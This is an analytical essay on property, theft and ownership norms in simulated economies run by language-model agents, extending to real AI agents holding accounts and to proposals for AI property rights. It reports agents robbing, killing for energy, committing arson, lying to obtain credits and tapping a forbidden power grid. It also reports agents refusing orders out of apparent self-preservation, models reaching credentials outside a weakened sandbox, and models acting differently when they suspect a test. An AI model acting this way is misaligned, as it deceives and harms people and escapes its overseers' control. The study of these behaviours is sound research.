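The earliest version of Fruit Market, from 2018, produced no trade. An agent that learns to eat fruit immediately after picking it has nothing left to offer, so it never discovers that another agent would give it something better in exchange.

Durable goods and secure ownership were not enough to make agents save, and without savings they had nothing to trade. The designers solved this by making players hungry. A player that hasn't eaten for 30 steps loses a point at every step until it eats. Agents therefore began to carry spare fruit, and some happened to offer it to others. Hunger also gave apple farmers a reason to pick apples, which they could get quickly, instead of spending most of their time trying to pick bananas. When Johanson and colleagues removed hunger but made farmers unable to pick the other kind of fruit, trade still developed, though later.

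Trade also depended on the effort of moving. Each step normally deducted a quarter of a point, so an agent would fetch distant fruit only if the price made it worthwhile. When each step deducted a full point, trade largely disappeared. The learning method made an even greater difference. With an older method, half of the agents never did better than an agent that stood still and starved.

Johanson and colleagues also tried replacing the automatic swap with actions for dropping fruit on the ground or giving it to the nearest player. The recipient could keep the fruit and give nothing back. Agents tried these actions briefly and then stopped using them. Trade had never developed, so theft didn't destroy it. The designers attribute this to agents exploring at random, since two such agents are very unlikely to give each other the right fruit at about the same time.

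An automatic swap isn't essential for exchange, however, since the agents in the campfire game learned to trade without one.

### A town where money stops moving

Researchers have since built simulated economies with language-model agents. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the field and found that few of these economies develop their own institutions. Designers therefore probably still write the ownership rules in most of them.

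*But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) describes a simulation of the lakeside district of Pokhara, Nepal, with 100 language-model agents. The agents work shifts and buy food, and some run businesses. The program records every payment, and money enters or leaves only through accounts for tourists and the government. Regmi and colleagues name only some of each agent's 19 tools, and none of those lets an agent take money or goods from another.

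Most runs lasted two simulated weeks. When tourists arrived 12 times as often, business revenue rose 4.6-fold, because 1.5 times as many businesses made sales and each of those took in about three times as much. Total wages rose by only 3%, which could be chance, and owners changed the prices of about 0.3% of the items on their menus. The Gini coefficient of the agents' personal wealth stayed at 0.67 and did not reflect the money building up in the businesses.

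Giving money directly to agents did not make it circulate either. One day into a run, the government gave 20 randomly chosen agents 5,000 rupees each, about a fifth of median wealth. Thirteen days later, 96.7% of the gap this created between them and the other 80 agents remained. The recipients had each spent only about 200 rupees more than the others, or 4% of the gift, and even that difference could be due to chance. Regmi and colleagues cite estimates that people spend 20% to 50% of such windfalls, although the comparison is fair only if both figures cover a similar length of time.

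Regmi and colleagues describe the agents as savers rather than spenders. Money didn't rot and nobody could steal it, so agents lost nothing by holding it. But an agent that leaves money unspent doesn't necessarily want to accumulate it. The only buying tool named in the study is for food, and an agent that has eaten may see little reason to buy more. Agents also seldom used some of their tools. Owners set prices about 18 times per run, out of roughly 28,000 tool calls. The researchers suggest reminding owners that they can raise wages, but haven't tested whether this would help.

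### Longer runs and a different model

The agents' wealth ranking barely changed over two weeks but changed more in longer runs. In the table, a rank correlation of 1 would mean that agents finished in the same order they started in.

| Simulated weeks | Runs | Rank correlation of starting and final wealth | Agents that moved to a different fifth of the ranking | Final Gini coefficient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
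| 2 | 9 | 0.964 | 21% | 0.672 |
| 12 | 4 | 0.832 | 45% | 0.654 |
| 26 | 1 | 0.752 | 46% | 0.643 |

If every fortnight had reshuffled the ranking as much as the first, the correlation would have fallen to about 0.80 after 12 weeks and 0.62 after 26. It fell more slowly, perhaps because some advantages last, such as owning a busy restaurant, but the 26-week figure comes from a single run. The Gini coefficient was already high at the start of the simulation, so the agents did not create most of this inequality by trading. The coefficient later fell slightly.

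Regmi and colleagues then replaced the model that controlled the agents, Qwen3.8-27B, with gpt-oss-20b. The Gini coefficient rose by 6%, median wealth fell by 23%, and the share of agents that moved to a different fifth of the wealth distribution rose by 62%. Each change went in the same direction in all nine matched pairs of runs. Removing the agents' memory tools had no detectable effect on the economy, but six pairs of runs may be too few to detect a modest effect.

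Failed actions, rather than different preferences for saving, may explain the difference between the two models. Under gpt-oss-20b, the agents' economic actions failed more than twice as often, and an agent that repeatedly fails to start a shift or buy a meal will end up with a different balance regardless of its preference for saving. Comparing only successful actions would help separate a model's preferences from its mistakes.

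## Language-model societies in which agents can rob each other

The residents of the simulated Pokhara had no tool for taking each other's money. In three other studies, researchers let language-model agents rob each other but gave them very different instructions about it. In *Artificial Leviathan*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024) told their agents to be self-centred and presented robbery as a route to status. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) listed killing for energy among the available actions and set no goal. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) told their agents that theft was illegal.

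### Robbery and submission

The philosopher Thomas Hobbes described life without government as a war of all against all, and thought people would escape it by submitting to a ruler. Dai and colleagues wanted to see whether agents controlled by GPT-3.5, a now-obsolete model, would do the same.

In Dai and colleagues' simulation, nine agents start with 2 units of food and 10 units of land each. Every day, each agent eats 1 unit of food and can farm, trade, rob or donate. A harvest equals the agent's land times a random number between 0 and 1, so 10 units of land produce 5 units of food on average. Everyone could live well by farming, although Dai and colleagues describe these conditions as scarcity. Robbery is tempting mainly because a successful robber gains status as well as goods.

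The victim of a robbery can resist or concede. If it resists, the robber wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−d)),

where d is the robber's strength minus the victim's. Strengths vary so little in the basic version that the stronger of two typical agents wins only about 56% of their fights. A long losing streak is therefore mostly bad luck, but the prompt tells agents to take it as a sign that they will keep losing.

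An agent that concedes permanently becomes the robber's subordinate. It can't refuse its superior's later demands, and in return the superior must protect it from everyone else. If the superior concedes to another agent, its subordinates come under that agent too.

In the run that Dai and colleagues describe in detail, robberies at first made up more than 60% of all actions. By day 21, every agent had submitted to a single ruler, directly or through a chain of superiors. All four runs of the basic version ended with one ruler. The table gives averages over 85 runs, most with altered settings.

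| Share of all actions | Before everyone submits to one ruler | Afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robberies | 39% | 4% |
| Robberies that the victim resists | 31% | 1% |
| Farming | 48% | 74% |
| Offers to trade | 13% | 23% |
| Offers that the other agent accepts | 4% | 7% |

A subordinate's food is then fairly safe from the other subordinates, but the ruler can take it at any time, so with respect to the ruler the subordinate has only possession, not property. The ruler also cannot protect anyone, and there is no third-party punishment, because none of the four actions lets an agent defend another or punish a robber.

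The rules also made a single ruler the most likely outcome. Each time an independent agent submits, the number of independent agents falls by one, and it can never rise. After eight submissions, one of the nine agents rules the rest. The simulation could therefore show only whether and how soon agents would submit.

In Dai and colleagues' simulation, the agents' behavior depended heavily on the prompt. The prompt gives each agent a score for aggressiveness and one for covetousness, and describes "a strong desire to live peacefully and avoid violent death". Agents read that they are free of ethical restraints, that they will rob if they have less than one unit of food, and that they should concede only after losing many times to the same opponent. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the agents' drives come from the prompt, and present the simulation as a thought experiment rather than a model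 of any real society.

A ruler emerged faster when agents had longer memories. In the basic version, agents remember the last 30 events that involved them. With a memory of only one day, it took more than 90 days on average for everyone to submit to one ruler, and Dai and colleagues mention cases in which this never happened. Across 83 runs, the correlation between memory length and the time until a ruler emerged was −0.38, so memory length accounts for about 15% of the variation. This result follows fairly directly from the instructions, since an agent that remembers only the previous day can hardly recall many losses to the same opponent. Erasing an agent's memory whenever it became a subordinate or a superior also lengthened the process, from 21 days to 36.

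Agents did respond to experience in one way that the prompt spelled out less fully. They waited longer to rob again after a victim fought back than after a victim gave in, so resistance delayed the next robbery for everyone.

Groups of 5, 9 and 15 agents robbed, farmed and traded at similar rates. Changing the scores for aggressiveness and covetousness also made little difference, possibly because the scores didn't fit the scale in the prompt. The prompt gives a range of 1.1 to 1.6 for covetousness, but the program drew it from a bell curve with a mean of 1.25 and a standard deviation of 5. If it used those numbers unchanged, about 96% of them fell outside the range.

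A technical setting called top-p mattered far more. It controls how many of the less likely next words a language model may use. When Dai and colleagues set top-p to 0.5, which limited the model to likelier words, agents did nothing but rob and resist, and a ruler emerged late or not at all. With top-p close to 1, some agents chose actions that didn't exist, such as "party" and "inherit". So peace in this society depended partly on how randomly the model chose its words.

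### Killing for energy

Masumori and Ikegami based their simulation on Sugarscape, a 1996 model in which simple programs compete for sugar. Their agents walk around a grid and use 2 units of energy to move or 1 to stay put. They gain 50 units from each energy source they reach, and die when their energy falls below zero. An agent can give energy to a neighbour or attack it, which kills the neighbour and transfers its energy to the attacker. Agents can't take energy from each other in any other way.

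The prompt explains these rules without telling agents to stay alive. Where energy was available and the population could grow to 60, the agents' behavior varied with the model controlling them. GPT-4o's agents shared often and attacked occasionally. Gemini 2.5 Flash's agents shared less when they attacked more. GPT-4.1-mini's agents tried to reproduce, shared little, and did not attack.

To create extreme scarcity, Masumori and Ikegami put two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no energy sources. An agent that stood still would last about 20 steps, and killing its neighbour could at most double that. In a second version, they added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" to the prompt.

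In a separate experiment, the researchers told agents to fetch treasure and warned them that reaching it meant crossing poison that would soon kill them. The table shows how often each model's agents responded in each way.

| Model | Attacked | Shared | Attacked in the "game" version | Shared in the "game" version | Obeyed the order to cross poison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 0% | 17% | 17% | 33% |
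| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 17% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 83% |

The percentages and averages that Masumori and Ikegami report are consistent with six trials per model in each version, which is too few for small differences to be meaningful. Even GPT-4o's drop from five attacks in six trials to one could be luck, since chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 8% of the time.

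Masumori and Ikegami conclude that the models have a survival instinct. When the path was safe, every model except GPT-4o-mini always obeyed the order to fetch the treasure, so poison on the path clearly made a difference. But an agent that expects to die on the way may refuse only because it couldn't then bring back the treasure.

A single instinct also doesn't seem to explain the results in the table, because whatever made agents protect their own lives did not reliably make them take energy from others. Gemini 2.5 Pro's agents killed for energy in half of the trials, yet always walked into the poison when told to. Claude 3.5 Haiku's agents usually gave energy away when they were close to death, but mostly refused to cross the poison.

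Some agents apologised to their victims, as if attacking them were wrong, but attacked anyway. One wrote, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack."

### Fifteen days under a ban on theft

In Emergence World, ten agents live in a simulated town for 15 days. Each starts with 3 credits, which it needs to recharge its energy, and dies if its energy runs out. Agents earn more credits by presenting their achievements to the others, who vote on which agents deserve a grant. They can also give credits away or steal them. A thief takes everything the victim has, up to 10 credits, and then runs home.

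The victim and any bystanders know who the thief was, as in Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson's virtual village, so nobody has to work out whether a theft took place. The prompt describes stealing as illegal and risky, and the stealing tool's description calls it a criminal act. The town's original constitution doesn't mention theft, but agents can amend it, or punish or remove a member, if 70% of them agree.

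Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) report in *Guardrails Between Agents* that complaints at the town's police station had no effect. They rebuilt the simulation with working penalties and found that the penalties did not change the main offender's behaviour.

Akkil and colleagues ran four worlds in which a different model controlled all ten agents, and a fifth with a mixture of the four models. All five worlds had the same roles, rules and starting credits. The crime totals for the single-model worlds come from Angelo (2026), *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*.

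| Model | Agents alive after 15 days | Crimes | Gini coefficient of survivors' credits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 0.51 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | – |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | – |
| Mixed | 3 | 237 | 0.59 |

Each row describes one representative run. Akkil and colleagues ran every world several times and report that the general outcome was the same each time, although the numbers varied. They chose cheaper models instead of each company's best, so the table is not a ranking of the companies.

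All of Grok's agents died within four days, but crime doesn't explain why they died and Gemini's didn't. The Gemini world had about 4.6 crimes per agent per day. The Grok world's rate comes out the same if we count four full days for every agent, but some died sooner, so the actual rate was somewhat higher. Crimes made up a slightly larger share of all actions in the Gemini world, at 5.3% against 4.6% in the Grok world.

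Agents in this simulation die only if they run out of energy or the others vote to remove them. Theft could still kill a victim indirectly by leaving it unable to pay for energy. But Angelo reports that GPT-5-mini's agents also all died, after only two crimes in seven days, because they neglected their own survival. A low crime rate can therefore mean either that agents respect each other's goods or that they are barely functioning.

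### How much of the crime was theft

Akkil and colleagues report thefts separately from other crimes only for the mixed world, where agents committed 24 thefts, 55 arsons and 158 other violations, mostly or entirely punches and threats. Thefts were about a tenth of the crimes. The arson figure may be too low, since the paper attributes 28 fires to one agent, Flora, in one passage and 56 in another.

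There is no such breakdown for the other worlds, but Akkil and colleagues describe the Grok world's crimes as mainly violence and arson. In the log of its first hour and a half, two agents punch each other over an insult about "whispers", and a theft follows more than an hour later. We can't assume that all 683 crimes in the Gemini world were failures to respect property.

The prompt may have made violence more attractive than theft. Agents have a need called Influence, and the prompt lists punching and intimidating others among the ways to satisfy it, although it also calls physical violence criminal. Stealing yields only what the victim is carrying, which may be very little.

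Inequality grew whether or not agents stole. Every agent started with 3 credits, so the Gini coefficient began at 0. Within 15 days it reached 0.48 in the Claude world, which had no thefts, and 0.51 in the Gemini world. New credits came from grants that agents awarded by vote, so the inequality more likely came from some agents repeatedly winning those votes than from robbery.

The mixed world's Gini coefficient was slightly higher, at 0.59, and close to the maximum of 0.67 for its three survivors. The maximum for ten agents is 0.9. One survivor held about nine-tenths of the three agents' credits, even though the mixed world had the most voluntary payments, at 4.4 credits per agent per day compared with 0.8 in the Claude world.

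Claude's agents sometimes lied to get credits. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 cases in which a Claude agent asked for help, claiming to have no credits, when records showed it still had some. They confirmed 7 such cases in the mixed world, 4 in the Grok world and 3 in the Gemini world. The Claude count exaggerates the difference because the same plea sent to five neighbours counts as five cases, and because Grok's agents had only four days to make such claims.

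Akkil and colleagues write that the town's rules also banned deception, but the prompt and tool descriptions they reproduce ban only violence, theft and arson. Claude's agents never broke the bans attached to particular tools. An agent that lies to get a gift achieves much the same thing as stealing without using the stealing tool.

On the first day, agents in the Claude world also created a lawful way to take credits by passing an "inaction tax" that redistributed credits from members who did too little. One agent's role description included instructions to push for taxes and penalties and to make doing nothing expensive, so the agents did not have to invent the idea. Agents in this world cast 98% of their votes in favour of proposals, so the vote for the tax is weak evidence that they had thought about who should own what.

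### The same models in mixed company

The mixed world contained two Claude agents, two GPT-5-mini agents, three Grok agents and three Gemini agents. Two of the Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 crimes and 20 of the 24 thefts.

| Model | Violations as a share of actions, in a world of its own | In the mixed world |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
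| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

Grok's agents changed the most between their own world and the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues suggest that more law-abiding neighbours restrained them. However, Grok played all ten roles in its own world and only three in the mixed one. Gemini took over as conflict mediator, a role whose description calls for physical confrontations, and as resource strategist, which involves destabilising rivals. Comparing Grok's agents in the same three roles in both worlds would show how much of the change came from their neighbours. Grok's agents also tended to answer one attack with another, so having only three of them in the mixed world may have led to fewer feuds.

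The change in Claude's behaviour is due to one agent, Kade, as the other Claude agent committed no violations. Kade had committed none in 1,826 actions in the Claude world. On day 10 in the mixed world, after Flora had burned down Kade's home and the library twice, Kade threatened Flora and stole from it twice. Those were Kade's only violations in 4,122 actions.

Akkil and colleagues call this "normative drift", meaning that an agent's conduct depends partly on the norms of those around it. Kade's conduct did depend on Flora's, but it looks more like retaliation than the adoption of a neighbour's habits, because Kade robbed only Flora, which had burned down its home. It wasn't third-party punishment either, because Kade was one of Flora's victims.

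### Norms from training

An agent that does not steal its neighbour's credits may be reproducing what its model learned from human writing rather than responding to anything in the town. Wilson's student participants similarly brought norms from home, whereas the agents in the berry game had to learn to punish from scratch.

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) discuss a study in which language-model agents, meeting in pairs, came to agree on a name. They object that the models may have recognised a well-known game and repeated its well-known result. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), by the team that ran the study, answers that training data is a real concern but does not rule out genuine group effects, such as biases that develop in the group as a whole and the existence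 of a critical mass.

Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, offer a way to test such claims. They would say that a group has a norm of its own if three things are true:

- Its members come to behave alike.
- The shared behaviour depends on how members reward or punish each other, or did so earlier in the group's history.
- Repeated runs from similar starting points settle on different behaviours, just as different countries drive on different sides of the road.

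Their definition is broad enough to include an ownership convention, because retaliation by a victim counts as punishment.

Anagnou and Salge don't apply these tests to Emergence World, but the published results suggest that the absence of crime in the Claude world would fail them. Its agents committed no crimes from the first day, before any of them could have learned from being punished or robbed. If a convention grew out of conflict, the results should show some of that conflict, as they do in Dai and colleagues' simulation, where the rate of robbery starts high and then falls.

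Repeated runs with the same model also had the same general outcome. In Wilson's whaling experiment, by contrast, only three of the six groups hunting easy prey were orderly, although all six played under the same rules. If peace in the Claude world had depended on what its agents happened to do to each other, some runs should have turned out differently.

Anagnou and Salge use the term "emulated regularity" for behaviour that a model copies from people without the social pressure that produced it among them. The peace in the Claude world fits that description. The agents could also have been obeying the law, since every agent had read that theft was illegal. Running the same world without the ban would help distinguish between the two explanations.

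The single ruler in Dai and colleagues' simulation doesn't pass the tests either. All four basic runs ended the same way, and the rules made any other lasting outcome unlikely. The prompt also gave the agents their reasons for fighting and submitting. In Masumori and Ikegami's simulation, by contrast, nobody told the agents to value their lives. Anagnou and Salge think the models learned to do this in training, because people mostly write about death as something to avoid.

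Masumori and Ikegami agree that the behaviour comes from human writing. They interpret GPT-4o's response to the word "game" as a sign that its attacks came from a real survival instinct, which a mere game did not trigger. The result fits recall of that writing at least as well, because a model that draws on stories might well behave differently in a story about a game. The sentence that added the word "game" did not change how much energy an attack would bring, so an agent that had worked out its best move from the rules should have made the same move in both versions.

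Claude's world had no crimes and Gemini's had 683, although all the agents read the same ban. Both models learned from large amounts of human text, but people have written about robbery as well as restraint, so that learning could explain either result and doesn't explain the difference. The difference must come from something more specific, such as the further training that companies give their models to shape how they respond. Anagnou and Salge propose comparing the same model before and after that training, which would show where a particular kind of restraint comes from.

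Recall alone also can't explain why a model behaves differently around different agents. Kade had the same training in both worlds but stole only in the one where another agent kept setting fire to its home. How agents treat each other in the simulation clearly affects what they do. But Kade may have learned from human writing how people respond to an arsonist, so its stealing isn't evidence of a new norm.

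A stronger experiment would remove the ban and replace words like "steal" and "credits" with invented ones, so that the prompt contained fewer hints about how people behave. Researchers could then run many copies of the world with the same model and see whether the agents settled on different rules in different copies. It would be especially informative if the agents in a few copies adopted a rule that people seldom follow, such as the anti-Bourgeois strategy, in which holders give way to newcomers. Removing the agents' ability to retaliate would show whether retaliation kept the rule in place. The researchers would have to count thefts and ignore promises, because Anagnou and Salge warn that an agent may apologise for an offence and then repeat it.

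## AI agents with accounts, credentials and computing power

The credits in Emergence World were worthless outside the simulation, but by late 2026 AI agents could spend real money. OpenAI's Dots are personal agents that browse the web, send email and buy things through whatever accounts their users connect. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI extended Dots from its $100-a-month plan to its $20 plan in December 2026. OpenAI gives every Dot a separate cloud computer, and users can link a Dot to any of over 4,000 apps, according to *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026). *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (Parvez, 2026) notes that both Dots and Meta's rival agent, Muse, can access their users' emails, logins and calendars.

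Agents differ in how much they can do without asking. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now wants access to your bank account* describes a link that lets ChatGPT read a user's balances and transactions but not move money. Dots can buy things, but they ask for approval before sensitive actions. Ortutay and Sweet (2026) report in *Visa thinks it's a great idea for AI agents to shop* that Visa wants agents to shop and pay without human approval.

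### Who owns what an agent holds

An AI agent isn't a legal person, so it can't sue a thief, owe a debt or own anything, including the accounts, credentials and computing power it uses. Money in an account connected to the agent still belongs to the user. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, software can make a contract that nobody has reviewed, and the contract binds the person using the software.

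Computing power belongs to whoever owns the machines, and customers buy the right to use it, often as prepaid credits. An agent may spend those credits, but it doesn't control the supply. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI began running some of the Dots' tasks on cheaper models.

Anyone who knows a crypto wallet's private key, a long secret number, can spend what is in the wallet, and no bank can reverse the payment. An agent with the only copy of a key would control the money more completely than a Dot controls a bank account, although a court would still look for a person or company that owned the money. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that American law already allows software to run a company that no person owns. An agent could control such a company, and the company could own the wallet. Other lawyers doubt that courts would accept this.

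Hodgson's distinction fits these arrangements well. The users have property, because a legal authority enforces their rights, and the agents have at most possession.

### How models judge ownership

An agent that owns nothing still has to judge who owns what, if only to know whose permission it needs. In *Who Owns That?*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) presented 42 ownership disputes, each with two to four claimants, to 108 people recruited in China and 24 language model configurations. Respondents divided 100 points among the claimants according to how strongly the thing belonged to each. Each model configuration answered five times.

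The researchers measured similarity by how many points two answers have in common. An 80–20 split and a 50–50 split have 70 of 100 points in common, so their similarity is 0.70. The average similarity was also 0.70 between two people, 0.698 between a person and a model, and 0.829 between two models.

Models also divided things more evenly than people did. On a scale from 0, when one claimant gets everything, to 1, when all claimants get the same amount, models averaged 0.79 and people 0.51. With two claimants, those values correspond to splits of about 76 to 24 and 89 to 11.

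People shared a judgment in 18 of the 42 disputes and split into distinct camps in 14. Models shared a judgment in 28 and split into camps in 5. Answers were scattered in each group's remaining disputes. The table shows where answers clustered in three of the disputes.

| Dispute | Points to | People | Models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A sword forged from someone else's iron | The maker | Two camps, at 14 and 70 | One cluster, at 70 |
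| A tent that one partner bought and both used | The buyer | Two camps, at 51 and 100 | One cluster, at 70 |
| Amber that a wave carried away from its first finder | The later finder | One cluster, at 100 | Two camps, at 40 and 70 |

The amber resembles the circle that Green lost and Teal caught in Wilson's whaling experiment. People in this study mostly took Teal's view of such cases, while the models gave the first finder a substantial share.

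Agents that agree about who has the better claim have less reason to fight. The Bourgeois rule works because both contestants can see who the owner is, so greater agreement between models could lower contestability, μ. But two agents acting for the two partners could agree on an answer of 70 to 30 and still argue over the tent, because those numbers don't settle who should give way.

Some details of the disputes also affected the models' judgments differently from people's. When the material was gold instead of grass, the maker's share fell by 43 points among people and 21 among models. When others publicly recognised a later holder as the owner, models gave that holder 16 points more than in a comparable dispute without such recognition, while people gave about 4 points less. The disputes differed in other ways too, so recognition may not fully explain the change. If it does, models could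 be easy to mislead online, where one person can create many accounts that vouch for the same false owner.

The study used mostly everyday objects, so it doesn't show how models would judge a dispute over a shared password or a cloud account. Xiao and colleagues also didn't test whether a model acts on its stated judgments when it works as an agent.

### What agents take

Mohammadi and Yavari (2025), in *Survival at Any Cost?*, gave agents a resource that they could take only by harming people. Four copies of the same model try to survive for 13 turns, and each uses one unit of power per turn. They can draw on a shared battery or tap an electricity grid that supplies 10 units at a time. The agents' prompt includes a warning that the grid powers hospitals and homes, and that tapping it harms people and is forbidden. These people aren't simulated as agents, so they can't defend the grid.

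When power is scarce, all four agents can survive if each takes 2.5 units from the battery. In the other two versions, they start with enough to survive without taking anything.

The 11 models, all now old, differed widely in behavior. Claude 3.5 Haiku's agents almost never tapped the grid. Qwen2.5-72B's agents tapped it 31.3 times per run when power was scarce and 19.7 times when it was plentiful. Gemini 2.0 Flash's agents tapped it in 69% of their turns when power was scarce and 47% when it was plentiful. Five of the 11 behaved significantly differently when power was scarce than when it was plentiful.

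Qwen's agents took far more than they needed. At 10 units per tap, they took about 313 units per run under scarcity, six times the 52 units that four agents use in 13 turns. Under plenty, they took about 197 units, although they needed none. The game ended after 13 turns, so they had no later turns to save for.

The agents almost never gave each other power. At most about half of those that didn't touch the grid survived, although equal shares of the battery would have kept everyone alive. In Masumori and Ikegami's simulation, agents running on Claude 3.5 Haiku usually shared energy, but the neighbour stood next to them. Here the giver and receiver first had to meet in a particular room, which may have discouraged sharing.

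Mohammadi and Yavari then gave two of the worst offenders a kind of artificial conscience. After an agent tapped the grid, they told it in its input that it felt guilty and wanted to make amends. After it helped others, they told it that it felt satisfied. Like the internal penalty that made Oldenburg and Tan's agents obey rules, this works without any action by a victim or bystander. The table shows the average number of taps per run.

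| | Qwen, scarce power | Qwen, plentiful power | Gemini, scarce power | Gemini, plentiful power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moral instructions in the prompt only | 20.8 | 1.8 | 8.5 | 2.7 |
| Messages after each act | 6.9 | 3.6 | 8.2 | 4.8 |
| Messages, with a memory of past guilt | 3.9 | 0.9 | 5.7 | 3.9 |

The messages helped Qwen's agents greatly when power was scarce. Some agents given only the instructions planned to tap the grid first and make up for it later, which they couldn't do so easily when the guilt came as a surprise. But the messages aren't always better, since Gemini's agents did best with instructions alone when power was plentiful.

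Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, a closed environment for running an agent safely, to test how often its Claude models would use credentials or files outside it. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, and Claude Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*.

A test like this is more informative than watching an agent in a secure sandbox, where it may stay inside only because it can't get out. The fall from 39% to about 3% therefore suggests a real change in behaviour, but it doesn't establish that the newer models respect other people's credentials. They may not always have noticed that they could get out, much as some Melting Pot agents stayed in their rooms because they had never learned to leave. Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude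 models to say it suspected a test. An agent that holds back because it thinks it is being watched may act differently at other times, and Anthropic accepts that this suspicion makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

### How software changes the six conditions

| Condition | A farmer's grain | A software agent's holdings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Storability | Lasts for seasons | Money lasts indefinitely, but credits and permissions can expire |
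| Horizon | A lifetime, or the children's lifetimes | One task, or as long as the agent's memory and deployment last |
| Theft | The owner loses the grain | The owner may still have the file and notice nothing |
| Cost of defence | Walls, guards and the risk of injury | Access controls, which platforms mostly provide |
| Clarity of possession | One household fills and guards the store | Several agents can use the same credential at once |
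| Enforcement | The holder, the neighbours and later the courts | Platforms, banks and courts, acting against the people behind the agent |

Taking money or computing time deprives the owner of it, like taking a seed in Wilson and Buchanan's experiment. Copying a file leaves the original where it was, like copying a disc. Copying a password also takes nothing from the owner, but someone can use the copy to empty an account. Two agents with the same password also can't tell which of them is the holder and which the intruder, so they can't apply the Bourgeois rule.

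An agent's possession of an account depends on permissions. A farmer can hide a jar of grain or fight for it, but if a user disconnects a bank account, the agent's next request fails. Whoever administers the permissions decides who keeps access, so the Hawk-Dove contest never takes place. Defending the account is easy for the user and almost impossible for the agent, unless the agent has obtained a copy of the credentials or control of the permissions.

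Copying agents makes inequality hard to measure. Suppose two companies each have 10 computing credits. One gives them all to a single agent, and the other divides them equally among nine agents. The Gini coefficient is 0 across companies but 0.4 across agents, although neither company is richer. An operator could also push a group past the critical mass for a convention by running more copies of an agent that follows it.

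Being able to copy agents also weakens punishment, because an operator who can immediately start a replacement loses almost nothing when a platform blocks one agent. Penalties therefore have to reach the operator.

An agent's planning horizon depends on how people deploy it. Suppose a user has a 2% chance each day of cancelling an agent. If the agent cared only about its own future use of an account, that risk alone would give it a discount factor γ of 0.98 per day, or a horizon of about 50 days. An agent that starts each task with no record of the last can't plan even that far. But if a new model inherits the old one's notes and wallet, it can continue the old one's plans. An agent that faithfully serves its user should also plan as far ahead as the user wants, even if it will soon be replaced.

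### What carries over from the earlier cases

Results that rest on arithmetic or on the meaning of the terms carry over best. Investment still requires patience and reasonably secure possession, although with a personal agent the user usually needs them, not the agent. Holdings can still be unequal when possession is secure, as they were among the apple and banana farmers in Fruit Market. And leaving something alone is evidence of restraint only if the agent could have taken it, so ChatGPT's read-only bank link is no evidence that it respects people's money.

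It also seems safe to infer that an agent's conduct depends on the model behind it and the agents around it. The results from Emergence World and from Mohammadi and Yavari's grid both support at least the dependence on the model. The size of the effect will differ for agents with real accounts, and probably for newer models.

Agents working for different users might develop ownership conventions of their own, but this is conjecture. They would have to meet repeatedly, be able to take each other's goods, and change their behavior in response to what happened. Most personal agents now deal with shops and email accounts rather than with each other, under rules that people wrote.

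Whether AI agents would lose enough by fighting to be deterred from it, as the Bourgeois rule requires, is also conjecture. An agent that can restart from a copy might lose very little, which would make it more willing to fight. But this assumes that it values the copy's future as its own, and nobody knows whether future agents will.

### Should AI systems own property?

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that advanced AI systems should be able to own property. They mean systems much more capable than a shopping agent, with goals that conflict with people's. Under current law, people may switch such a system off, retrain it or take whatever it produces. Salib and Goldstein think this creates a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, although both would be better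 off if neither attacked.

They propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages. People and AI systems could then trade, and each would have something to lose by attacking the other. A contract is worth little without property rights, since the other side could take back the payment. The argument doesn't depend on whether AI systems are conscious, because the rights are meant to protect people.

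Suppose, as an invented example, that an AI system could gain 50 from an attack, after allowing for the chance of failure, or 1 per step from trade. With γ = 0.99, trade is worth 100 in total, so the system does better by trading than attacking. But if at every step there is also a risk of about 1% that people will shut the system down or seize what it owns, trade is worth only 50 and the advantage of peace disappears. The rights must therefore be hard to take away, and the system must expect to be around long enough to use them.

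Yee's model gives the idea some support, since trade was stable in it. But a population of fighters was also stable when fighters lost little by fighting, which suggests that trading rights might preserve peace more easily than create it.

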